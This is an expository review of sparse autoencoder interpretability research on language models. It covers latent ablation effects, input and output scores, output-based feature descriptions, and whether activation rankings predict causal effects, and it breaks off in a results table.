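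Some latents have much larger effects, and the size varies with the kind of word:

| Kind of word | Latents | Mean change in logit | Equivalent change in odds | Share that moved the logit by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | −0.522 | −41% | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | −0.220 | −20% | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | −0.070 | −7% | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | −0.063 | −6% | 13% |
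| Abbreviations | 958 | −0.033 | −3% | 9% |

Content nouns make up just over half of the latents tested and digits less than 1%, so the figure for digits is not typical of the whole set. Even the 0.1 threshold is only a change of about 10% in the odds. The table pools all six models, so some of the differences between rows may come from differences between the models rather than the words.

Even a fairly large effect may not change the answer. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the museum, Tom gave a key to". The model preferred the correct name every time, by an average of 3.7 logits, or odds of about 40 to 1. Munigety trained a small SAE on sentences of this kind and found at least one latent for each of 16 names. Removing a name's latent reduced this lead by an average of 0.67 logits when that name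 was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. This cuts the odds to about 20 to 1, so the model would still nearly always choose correctly.

### Early and late layers

In Gemma 2, removing a latent changes the output more in later layers. With Gemma Scope on the 2B model, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. This makes sense because few layers remain to transform a late latent's contribution or add other information before the output matrix.

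Removing a latent in an early layer mainly disturbs the layers that follow. Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens after each later layer to measure how much the word's score had changed at that point. On the Gemma models, the total disturbance was 4 to 16 times greater for early removals than for late ones. Part of this difference may arise because an early removal has more later layers to disturb. The logit lens is also least reliable in the early layers, where many of these measurements were taken.

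The increase with depth does not hold for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest average drop, 1.83, came from layer 1. Excluding layer 0, the drops were smallest near the end of the network, reaching 0.11 in layer 30. Cho and colleagues base their account of depth on the Gemma results.

### Differences between SAEs

Cho and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the residual stream to rank the word among all tokens before and after removing its latent. They counted the word as recovered if its rank after removal was at most twice its earlier value. This happened for 96–98% of latents with LlamaScope, but only 62–71% with Gemma Scope on Gemma 2. They conclude that LlamaScope latents are locally redundant, meaning that other latents at the same position carry much of the same information.

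The term "recovered" is slightly misleading, because Cho and colleagues took both rankings at the layer of the removal, before any later layer could compensate for it. A high figure means that the ranked word lost little of its rank.

Removing LlamaScope latents can still have a sizeable effect on the final output, since Llama 3.1 8B has by far the largest median drop in logit of any model in the study. A word can lose a lot of logit and still count as recovered if it started far ahead of other words, or if it ranked so low that a further fall didn't double its rank. The counting rule also treats any rank better than fifth as fifth, so a word that falls from first to tenth still counts as recovered.

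The comparison between LlamaScope and Gemma Scope is also a comparison between models. All the LlamaScope results come from Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, which is derived from it, and all the Gemma Scope results come from Gemma models. Unlike Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B has separate input and output matrices. Cho and colleagues selected latents with the input matrix but ranked words with the output matrix, so a selected latent may have less influence on the ranking in Llama.

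Gemma 3 1B is the exception. With Gemma Scope SAEs, 91% of latents met the recovery criterion, close to the LlamaScope figures, and the drop in logit was significant in only about a third of layers. With BatchTopK SAEs, 68% of latents met the criterion. The model is the same, so the difference must come from the SAEs. Gemma Scope also gives quite different results on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, so an SAE's collection doesn't predict how much its latents will matter.

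The activation function can't explain the pattern by itself. LlamaScope's SAEs were originally TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each token, so whether one latent is active depends on the others. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which lets each latent activate independently. Cho and colleagues compared the two approaches on Gemma in two ways, using words for which both SAEs had a latent. In the first comparison, removing BatchTopK latents lowered the word's rank by 278 places on average, against 196 for Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents. The second used TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of equal size, both from the community set and trained on the same layer. There, removing JumpReLU latents had the larger effect, at 311 places against 200. The training data, the number of latents and other details of the training recipe remain possible explanations, and nobody has yet separated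 their effects.

For some words, the effect depends heavily on the choice of SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, both Gemma Scope and the BatchTopK SAE have a latent for "al", as in "et al.". Removing the Gemma Scope latent lowers the logit by 0.38, which reduces the odds by about a third, while removing the BatchTopK latent lowers it by 2.72, which reduces the odds by more than 90%. The two SAEs agreed much better on code and mathematical terms. For 93% of these, removing either SAE's latent disturbed nearly the same number of later layers, compared with 29% for function words.

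### Why the effects are often small

When removing a latent has a weak effect, the simplest explanation is that the model makes little use of it, as the 593 latents in GPT-2 suggest. But the latent may still represent something important.

One possible reason is redundancy. LlamaScope's high recovery figures fit this explanation, but a direct test would compare removing the latents one at a time with removing them together. Munigety removed 15 name latents at once, and GPT-2 small still answered 98% of the prompts correctly. Munigety concluded that the network has redundant pathways, but the ten most selective latents were each selective for a different name, so most of the 15 were irrelevant to any one sentence. Joint removal can have a large effect when the latents are relevant to the same task. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), removing nine latents cut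 accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, though this doesn't show that each was necessary.

Alternatively, an SAE may divide a concept among several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses the general concept. In a related problem called absorption, a general latent stops firing where a more specific one covers the case. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this with a latent for words beginning with S that fires on seven out of ten such words, while two specific latents cover "short", "small" and "sound". Removing the general latent does not change the output on those three words, because it is already inactive there.

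Cho and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this kind of sharing. They compared TopK SAEs for layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B that allow 25, 50, 75 or 100 active latents per token. As that number rose, the average drop in logit shrank steadily from 0.152 to 0.036, which one would expect if more latents shared the same content. Three JumpReLU SAEs with different numbers of active latents showed no such trend.

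Later layers might also compensate for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer's output, another layer made up for part of it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the finding to individual attention heads on ordinary text, where the compensation was incomplete and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing is actively repairing the damage. In their account, some later components always push against a signal in proportion to its strength:

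$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal and $E_r$ is the response of a later component $r$. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposing response, which looks like compensation. This relationship held for 68 of the 81 later directions tested across four models. But all three studies removed or varied ordinary model components, not SAE latents. The recovery figures from Cho and colleagues don't show whether later layers compensate for a removed latent, because they were measured before any later layer had run.

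Low natural activation is a better-tested explanation. Cho and colleagues divided their latents into four groups by activation strength and found that the advantage over random controls grew from the weakest group to the strongest. The advantage was still significant in the weakest group, so activation strength explains only part of the variation. The model may also be insensitive to small changes. When Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's residual stream along the direction of an SAE's reconstruction error, the output barely changed at first and then changed roughly in proportion to the distance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) left it to future work to check whether individual latents also have a threshold below which changes barely affect the output.

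An intervention's effect on the output doesn't depend only on how far it moves the residual stream. Lee and Heimersheim describe an Anthropic experiment in which removing latents changed the output far more than doubling them, although both move the residual stream by the same distance. They suspect that subtracting part of the original activation is especially disruptive. According to *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), standard sparse autoencoder training tends to neglect features that have small activations but a strong influence on the output. Some of the model's most influential directions may therefore be missing from the latents that researchers test.

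Finally, a latent may matter only in certain contexts. When Munigety reworded the sentences about names, the latents fired almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. For the name "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The position an experimenter examines can also matter. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that some latents with a non-negligible effect never fire at the final token, where a probe would look for them. Cho and colleagues avoid that problem by including every position where a latent fires, but they average the effect over all of them. A latent that changes the logit by 2 in one context out of 100 and has no effect in the others would have an average effect of 0.02.

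## Which latents detect patterns and which promote tokens?

A latent whose decoder direction points towards the word "Manhattan" may fire after the model reads the word or just before the model writes it. Arad and colleagues devised two scores to distinguish these two kinds of latent and applied them to Gemma 2. A later study of the same model family found that most latents don't fit neatly into either group, because they detect one concept and promote a related one.

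### Prediction neurons

Researchers had already drawn a similar distinction among neurons, the individual units of a transformer's feed-forward layers. Like a latent, a neuron has separate input and output weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons' output weights with the unembedding, much as the logit lens does, and looked at how the resulting scores were spread over the vocabulary. One of their measures was kurtosis, which *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) defines for a neuron's logits $z$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, as

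$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. A neuron that raised 20 of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens by the same amount and did not change the rest would have a kurtosis of about 2,500. High kurtosis therefore identifies neurons that act strongly on a few tokens. The skew, which uses the third power instead of the fourth, is positive if the neuron promotes those tokens and negative if it suppresses them.

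Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 models that promote or suppress a recognisable set of tokens. Some promote second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers, for example, and one makes every whole number from 1700 to 2050 less likely, a range that covers most years a text would mention. The suppressing neurons are typically in later layers than the promoting ones. According to Arad and colleagues, Lad and colleagues also found that prediction neurons emerge after about the midpoint of the network.

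Kurtosis and skew depend only on the weights, so they predict a latent's effect without testing it. Arad and colleagues test the effect by amplifying a latent and measuring what happens to the tokens it should promote.

### The input and output scores

Both scores start from a latent's 20 highest-scoring logit-lens tokens, here called $L$. Arad and colleagues take between 20 and 100 passages that strongly activate the latent from Neuronpedia, a public database of latents, and note the token in each passage where the latent fires most strongly. If $T$ is the collection of those tokens, the input score is the share of them that also appear in $L$:

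$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without amplifying the latent. They use the steering method described earlier, with a factor of 10. They then find the best-ranked token from $L$, written $\ell^*$, and weight its probability $p$ by its rank $r$ in the vocabulary $V$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right) p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{amplified}} - P_{\mathrm{unmodified}}$$

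Weighting by rank makes little difference in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability. On a neutral prompt, the listed tokens also have almost no probability before the latent is amplified, so the output score is roughly the probability that the best listed token reaches afterwards.

Every live latent detects something, but the input score measures this only indirectly, by how well the tokens a latent detects match the ones its decoder direction favours. For example, the latent for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on misspelled variable names. It would probably have a low input score however reliably it detected them, because a list of 20 tokens can't contain every misspelling.

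### The "primary" and "hair" latents

Arad and colleagues illustrate the two types with a latent from layer 8 and another from layer 22. The top five logit-lens tokens for the layer 8 latent are all forms of the word "primary", and the latent mostly fires on that word, so its input score is 0.822. But its output score is only 0.000005, because even the most likely of these tokens has about the probability it would have if the model picked a token at random.

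When the latent is amplified at low strength, the model continues the opening "She saw a" with a woman dressed in black. At medium strength it writes about "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son", and at high strength it mostly repeats the word "school". Amplifying the latent seems to have much the same effect as putting "primary" in the prompt, and the model continues with "school", which often follows "primary".

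The layer 22 latent has the opposite scores. Its top five tokens are all forms of "hair", but it doesn't fire most strongly on any of its listed tokens, so its input score is 0. Its output score is 0.808. At the best strength, the model writes about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess", and at high strength it repeats "hair".

The "primary" latent clearly affects the output, although Arad and colleagues conclude that it fails to steer the model in any meaningful way. Their conclusion is fair if the aim is to make the model write about the word "primary". The latent's output score is close to zero because "school" is apparently not among its 20 listed tokens. They also count the medium-strength text as showing no effect, although the model could plausibly mention a teacher if it had, in effect, just read "primary". The two latents differ less in whether they affect the output than in whether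 the logit lens predicts what that effect will be.

### Early, middle and late layers

To see how common each type is, Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, or 2,600 and 4,200 latents in total. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. The pattern was similar in both models:

| Part of the network | Input scores | Output scores |
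|---|---|---|
| First half | High | Near zero |
| Between the two | Low | Low |
| Last third | Near zero | High |

These are typical values, and latents vary within each layer. Most latents scored high on one measure and nearly zero on the other.

The pattern fits a network that processes its input in earlier layers and predicts the next token in later ones. It also matches GPT-2, where prediction neurons are in the late layers. But because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, the lists for early latents may only repeat the words those latents detect.

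Liu and Deng tested how much this matters by comparing Gemma 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices. For each latent, they applied the ordinary logit lens to the decoder direction, and multiplied the encoder vector by the input embeddings to find the tokens most likely to switch the latent on. Neither projection requires running the model on text.

They counted a list of tokens as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores of its top 100 were concentrated on a few tokens. They set the threshold for each of these three measures at its median in one reference layer and applied it to all the other layers. The percentages are therefore somewhat arbitrary. In Gemma 2 2B, an average of 24% of latents per layer had coherent lists on the decoder side, but stricter or looser thresholds gave anything from 10% to 50%. Changing the thresholds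 hardly affected the shape of the curve across layers.

Liu and Deng found that in Gemma 2, coherent lists were common in the early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end, with both the decoder and encoder projections. In Llama, almost no latents in the first layers had coherent lists with the decoder projection, but the share rose to over 50% in the last layer. With the encoder projection, coherent lists were very common at first and almost disappeared after the first third of the network.

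The Llama results therefore support the idea that early latents recognise tokens and late latents predict them. But they also suggest that Arad and colleagues' input score would not carry over to models like Llama. The score relies on a latent's decoder direction giving a coherent list of tokens, and an early Llama latent can recognise a word clearly without giving one. Arad and colleagues caution that they tested only Gemma 2 and its Gemma Scope SAEs.

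Liu and Deng also tested whether the coherent lists predict the latents' effects. At each of eight layers in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama, they chose 100 latents with coherent lists and zero-ablated each one at the token where it peaked, in the text that activated it most. For comparison, they ablated a latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length but no coherent list. Ablating the latents with coherent lists changed the logit of their top listed token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while ablating the comparison latents changed the same logit by at most 0.13.

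These effects are far larger than the typical changes Cho and colleagues measured, mainly because Liu and Deng tested each latent at its peak instead of averaging over all the text where it fires. They also recorded the size of the change but not its direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the median was already 1.4 at layer 5, so early latents can change the logits of their listed tokens considerably. But as with "Manhattan", a large change in the logit of a word the model has just read may not affect the text it generates.

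### What a low score on both can mean

The middle-layer latents have low scores on both measures. Some may have little effect, but the scores can't establish this because both depend on the same 20 tokens. If the logit lens gives an uninformative list, both scores will be low whatever the latent does. Liu and Deng's results suggest that this often happens in Gemma's middle layers, where coherent lists are rarest.

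The output score can also miss a latent that mainly suppresses tokens, because it only measures increases in the probability of the tokens at the top of the list. A latent might instead change the model's confidence without favouring any particular word. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 that do this, and others that effectively switch an attention head on or off.

The best-documented alternative is for a latent to affect attention by changing which positions the next layer reads from. Liu and Deng estimated this from the weights by calculating how each latent in an SAE would divide its attention among all the others. They called a latent a "query specialist" if, in at least one attention head, over 95% of its attention would go to ten latents. Query specialists made up 54% of latents in Gemma 2 9B, 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama.

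The competition is artificial because real text activates only a small fraction of the latents at once, but ablation on real prompts confirmed the effect. Removing query specialists changed the attention pattern in the predicted head far more than removing matched latents, and the specialist had the larger effect in 93–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Liu and Deng measured the change in attention, not the change in the model's final output, so a large effect on one head could have little influence on the text.

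In Gemma 2, the estimated attention scores peak in the middle layers. Latents without coherent token lists tend to have higher attention scores than latents with them, although the two groups overlap considerably. Attention is therefore a plausible role for many latents with low input and output scores, but nobody has yet tested the same latents with both methods.

The earlier Golden Gate Bridge and toxic persona demonstrations are another reason not to dismiss middle-layer latents, since both used latents from middle layers and had unmistakable effects. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o are much larger than Gemma 2, so their middle layers may work differently. Even so, a change of persona shows up over several sentences, and a test that looks only at the first token after "In my experience," could easily miss it.

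### Latents with high scores on both

A few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. Arad and colleagues call these hybrid latents and give five examples from Gemma 2 2B:

| Layer | Detected word | Input score | Output score | Word the steered model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | have | 0.911 | 0.126 | been |
| 13 | enter | 0.778 | 0.387 | into |
| 17 | long | 0.867 | 0.354 | term |
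| 18 | contact | 0.867 | 0.215 | lenses |
| 20 | mission | 0.867 | 0.299 | statement |

In each case, the model outputs a word that commonly accompanies the detected one. Forms of the detected word are at the top of the logit-lens list, and the accompanying word appears further down. For example, the list for "mission" includes "Impossible" and "Viejo", as in the film series "Mission: Impossible" and the Californian city Mission Viejo.

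Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Latents with a high output score and a low input score had negative average pointwise mutual information (PMI) between their top listed token and the tokens that the steered model wrote. These latents often make the model write the top token itself, and a word rarely appears twice in a row in ordinary text. Latents with high input scores had much higher PMI, whether or not their output scores were also high. The sample was small, with 100 to 200 word pairs per model.

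A hybrid latent may therefore be an ordinary input-side latent whose companion word happens to be in its top 20. The "primary" latent makes the model write "school" just as the "contact" latent makes it write "lenses". If "school" had been in the "primary" latent's top 20, its output score would probably have been much higher. Arad and colleagues suggest that hybrids may be worse for steering than you would expect from their output scores, since someone who amplifies a latent labelled "contact" presumably doesn't want text about lenses.

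### Describing latents by their output

Arad and colleagues sort latents by their effect but don't try to describe what each one does. Earlier in 2025, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues asked in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* whether descriptions based on a latent's output would be more useful than the usual labels. One of their examples is a latent that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Either fact alone is misleading, but together they suggest the latent helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

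They compared three kinds of evidence about a latent, each summarised by a language model. The first was the usual set of passages that activate the latent. The second was a list of the latent's highest and lowest logit-lens tokens. The third was a list of the tokens whose logits changed most on average when they clamped the latent to a high value on 32 random passages.

They tested a description against the latent's input by asking another model to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. They tested it against the output by steering the model with the latent and with two random ones, then asking a judge which of the three sets of texts matched the description, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

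Descriptions from activating text did better on the input test, and the two output-based kinds did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three kinds of evidence gave the best results overall, beating the best single method by 6–10% for latents from Gemma 2. The conventional labels are therefore incomplete, but they have some use in predicting a latent's effect. Consistent with this, Vetter and colleagues found that latents chosen by label steered far better than random ones.

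Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the activation-based and logit-lens descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 latents by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. Half the latents came from the residual stream and half from the outputs of the feed-forward layers. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of latents. For another 23%, they covered different aspects that made more sense together, as in the business and war example. For a further 23%, the logit-lens description was more general than the activation-based one, and for the remaining 13% the two were not clearly related.

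For a sample of apparently dead latents in Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based evidence to write about 1,600 prompts per latent. At least one prompt activated the latent for 62% of residual-stream latents, compared with 9% of those from the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start-of-text marker and one token. Some successes may be due to luck because there were so many attempts, but tokens linked to a latent's output were evidently often a good guide to what would activate it.

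Like Arad and colleagues' scores, the output-based methods can only describe effects that show up as particular tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say these methods might miss, for example, latents that track position in the text. The researchers also didn't distinguish between concepts that a latent promotes and those it suppresses.

### From one concept to another

In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues (a different group from Liu and Deng) presented Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation (DAFI) in *From Input to Output*. The method describes a latent's input side, its output side and the link between them. A language model agent proposes descriptions, tests them and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds.

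For the input, the agent writes prompts that should activate the latent and similar prompts that should not. At least 80% of each group must behave as expected. For the output, it amplifies the latent in text that already activates it, usually at the token where it fires most strongly. It then records the 30 tokens whose logits rise most, $T^+$, and the 30 whose logits fall most, $T^-$. A description's score is

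$$\frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

where $\Delta(v)$ is the change in token $v$'s logit and $a_v$ is 1 if the description fits the token and 0 if it doesn't. A description scores 1 if it covers all the promoted tokens and none of the suppressed ones, and needs at least 0.5 to pass. Liu and colleagues also call this an output score, but it measures how well a description fits a latent's effect, while Arad and colleagues' output score measures how far the latent raises its own logit-lens tokens.

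Liu and colleagues ran DAFI on 250 residual-stream latents from Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each of layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. For 215 of them, the descriptions of both ends passed. A language model, with the researchers reviewing its answers, then sorted these latents by how the two descriptions were related:

- **Equivalent (29.3%):** both ends express the same core concept.
- **Shift (63.7%):** the ends express different concepts, with a link between them that the evidence supports.
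- **Break (7.0%):** both descriptions are reliable, but the evidence doesn't establish a link.

| Layer | Text that activates the latent | Tokens that amplifying it promotes | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "progress" and related forms | whilst, enquiry | Break |
| 0 | "alone" | horrible, disgusting, cruel | Shift |
| 6 | Trucks | load, freight, sleeper | Shift |
| 12 | Tourism | Malibu, Kauai, Puglia | Shift |
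| 12 | Currencies | Somalia, Iraqi, Mexican | Shift |
| 24 | Eligibility for a programme | apply, file | Shift |
| 24 | Construction materials | mortar, limestone, blocks | Equivalent |

The boundaries between these categories are blurred. Two of the researchers independently labelled 40 latents and agreed on the relation for only 70%. One latent in the shift group fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes", "enacted" and "Code", so it could easily be labelled equivalent instead. The share of breaks may also be too low, because a language model can find some connection between most pairs of topics, and the classifier could already see DAFI's account of the link. Pairing the input description of one latent with the output description of another, and counting how often the classifier still reports a shift, would help test this.

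Gur-Arieh and colleagues' figures are not directly comparable, because half their latents came from feed-forward layers and they described the output using the logit lens instead of an intervention. They also had a separate category for more general concepts, some of which would count as shifts under DAFI. Still, both groups found that the activating text and the output are usually related, but that a description of the text is not enough to predict the output of most latents.

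Early-layer latents are harder to divide simply into input-side and output-side. Arad and colleagues' output scores are close to zero in the first half of Gemma 2, but DAFI's final descriptions fit the promoted tokens almost as well at layer 0 (0.682 on average) as at layer 24 (0.697). Amplifying an early latent therefore tends to promote tokens with a recognisable theme, even if they aren't the ones on its logit-lens list.

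Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the logit lens behaves. In shallow layers, the tokens it lists for a latent often resemble the text that activated the latent. In deep layers, they are closer to the real effect of steering. In middle layers, neither the listed tokens nor the activating text is a reliable guide. This pattern closely matches the layer profile that Arad and colleagues found, which suggests that their profile partly reflects where the logit lens works, not only a change in what latents do.

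Depth still matters in DAFI's results. Before any revision, the average description scored 0.230 at layer 0 and 0.468 at layer 24, so the effects of early latents were harder to describe at first. The agent then revised its descriptions using feedback from the same measure, which may have helped even out the final scores. Amplifying a latent where it is already active could also produce a clearer effect than amplifying it after "In my experience,".

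DAFI's measure also does not depend on how large an effect is. If every logit changed by a tenth as much, the score would be the same, because the formula divides by the total rise. Arad and colleagues' output score, by contrast, is high only if a listed token becomes likely enough for the model to write it. An early latent can therefore have an effect that DAFI describes accurately but is too weak to change the text. This is one reason researchers who want to steer a model still need to measure the size of the effect.

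## Can activation patterns tell which latents affect the output?

To find the latents behind a behaviour, researchers usually run the model on a collection of prompts, rank the latents by how closely their activations track the output, and then steer with or ablate the top-ranked ones. The ranking is convenient because it doesn't require interventions, but researchers who rely on it assume that the latents that track a behaviour best also affect it most. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, class this kind of evidence as associational, which is weaker than evidence from interventions.

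*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* by Guo, Li and Chen tests the assumption mathematically and on four models. The paper proves that observed activations and outputs don't in general determine the effect of changing a latent, or even whether that effect is positive or negative. The model's gradients provide the missing information, at least for small changes.

### Why observed activations are not enough

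Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and that the two were equal in every prompt a researcher had collected. The researcher also finds that the output always equals $a$. Many functions fit these observations perfectly:

| Possible output function | Output when $a = b$ | Effect of raising $a$ alone by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | +1 |
| $b$ | $a$ | 0 |
| $3a - 2b$ | $a$ | +3 |
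| $2b - a$ | $a$ | −1 |

In every row, $a$ correlates perfectly with the output. But steering with a latent whose decoder direction raises $a$ without changing $b$ could raise the output, lower it or have no effect on it. We can't tell which from the prompts, because $a$ and $b$ are equal in all of them and steering would make them differ.

The proof extends this idea to a real residual stream, which has thousands of coordinates. Let $x$ be the activations at all token positions together and $F(x)$ the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. A set of $n$ prompts shows how $F$ varies only along the differences between their activations, and these differences span at most $n - 1$ dimensions. Now consider a second function:

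$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

Here $x_1$ is the activation vector for one of the prompts, and $\zeta$ is any vector orthogonal to all the observed differences. The extra term is zero on every observed prompt, so $F_\zeta$ fits the data as well as $F$. But if an intervention moves the activations by $\bar{u}$ on average, its average effect under $F_\zeta$ differs from that under $F$ by $\bar{u} \cdot \zeta$. Unless $\bar{u}$ lies in the span of the observed differences, we can choose $\zeta$ to give the average effect any value. Correlations, rank tests, differences in averages and regression slopes are the same for every such $\zeta$, so none of them can determine the effect.

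The proof assumes that the output changes smoothly with the residual stream and that the intervention keeps the SAE's reconstruction error. It also assumes that adding a linear term to one candidate function produces another acceptable candidate. If we knew that the model belonged to a much narrower family of functions, we could rule out some of the alternatives. A limit on how sharply the function curves would not help, because a linear term adds no curvature.

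In Guo and colleagues' evaluation data, the part of a typical steering edit outside the observed span was more than 99.9% as long as the whole edit. This is unsurprising, because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, which span no more than 10 dimensions. A much larger collection would cover more directions, and if natural text varied in every direction, enough of it would remove this particular ambiguity.

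Rankings based on activations can still work despite this result. For example, the latents that Vetter and colleagues chose partly by label induced misalignment far more often than random ones. But such a ranking works because of some regularity in how models use their directions. Observations alone can't guarantee that regularity, so experiments have to establish how often these rankings work.

### Estimating an effect from the gradient

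A researcher with access to the model's weights doesn't need to infer $F$ from examples. Intervention attribution extends the gradient estimate that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet to any planned change to the activations. For one prompt, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model and record the residual stream, the latents' activations and the output of interest.
2. Run one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. This gives the rate at which the output would change with each coordinate of the residual stream, at every position.
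3. Write down the planned edit $\Delta(x)$. For steering, it is a fixed multiple of the decoder direction. For zero-ablation, it is $-z_f d_f$ at each position where the latent is active.
4. Multiply each coordinate of the edit by the matching coordinate of the gradient, and add up the products.

Averaging over prompts gives the attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\right]$$

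The gradient does not depend on which latent the researcher plans to change, so one backward pass per prompt is enough for every latent in the SAE.

Neel Nanda described this method in 2023 as attribution patching, which approximates experiments that copy activations from one prompt into another but uses less compute. Marks and colleagues used a version of it to find their circuits. Later work added corrections for where the gradient is misleading, such as in attention heads that are already close to fully on. Guo and colleagues instead use attribution as a standard for judging rankings based on activations.

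### Three sources of error in a probe

A ranking gives the order of the latents but not the size of their effects. To get a prediction that they could compare with attribution, Guo and colleagues used a linear probe, which here means a straight-line fit of the output against a latent's score. The score is the projection of the residual stream at the final token onto the latent's decoder direction. Multiplying the slope of the line by the average change in the score gives the probe's predicted effect, $\rho(\Delta)$. They prove that the gap between the two estimates splits exactly into three terms:

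$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual $s$ comes from curvature. A probe measures the slope between prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. On a curve, the two can be very different.

The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises because other parts of the residual stream vary with the latent's score. The probe's estimate for the latent includes their effects, although intervening on the latent would leave those parts unchanged. The term also covers the effects of ablating a latent at earlier tokens, which the probe does not account for.

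The remaining term, $e$, is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Ablation removes more on prompts where the latent is more active, and the output may also be most sensitive to the latent on those prompts. A probe does not capture this covariance because it uses only the average edit. The term is zero for steering by a fixed amount.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each:

| Source of the gap | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe | Gradient estimate |
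|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Two equal coordinates | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
| Edit varies with sensitivity | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the ablation example, the probe's estimate matches the full effect. Setting the activation to 0 changes the output by 0 on one prompt and by −1 on the other, an average of −0.5. The gradient estimate is twice as large because the curve flattens as the activation falls. The decomposition therefore explains why a probe and a gradient disagree, but not which is closer to the true effect.

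### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues compared both estimates with real interventions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one residual-stream SAE from the middle part of each model. The prompts covered eleven tasks, including naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test them. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, and compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length.

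They selected most of the latents with FDFI, a statistical method that scores how much each latent's activations help predict the output while allowing for correlations between latents. For these latents, the probe's slope was typically 22 to 36 times as large as the attribution for steering. Curvature and omitted variables both contributed substantially to this gap. Simulations with sampling noise alone produced a much smaller gap.

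To test small steering edits, they chose up to ten latents per task with the steepest probe slopes and moved the residual stream slightly in both directions. These edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Attribution predicted the correct sign in all 380 cases and almost exactly the right size, while the probe typically overstated the response by a factor of 130 to 400. But attribution's accuracy here was nearly guaranteed, because a gradient is by definition the response to a very small change.

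Ablation is a more demanding test because it removes a latent's whole activation. The table shows how often each estimate had the same sign as the actual effect, excluding ablations with no effect, and how strongly estimated and actual effects correlated within a task.

| Model | Correct sign: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Correlation: gradient | Correlation: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
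| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
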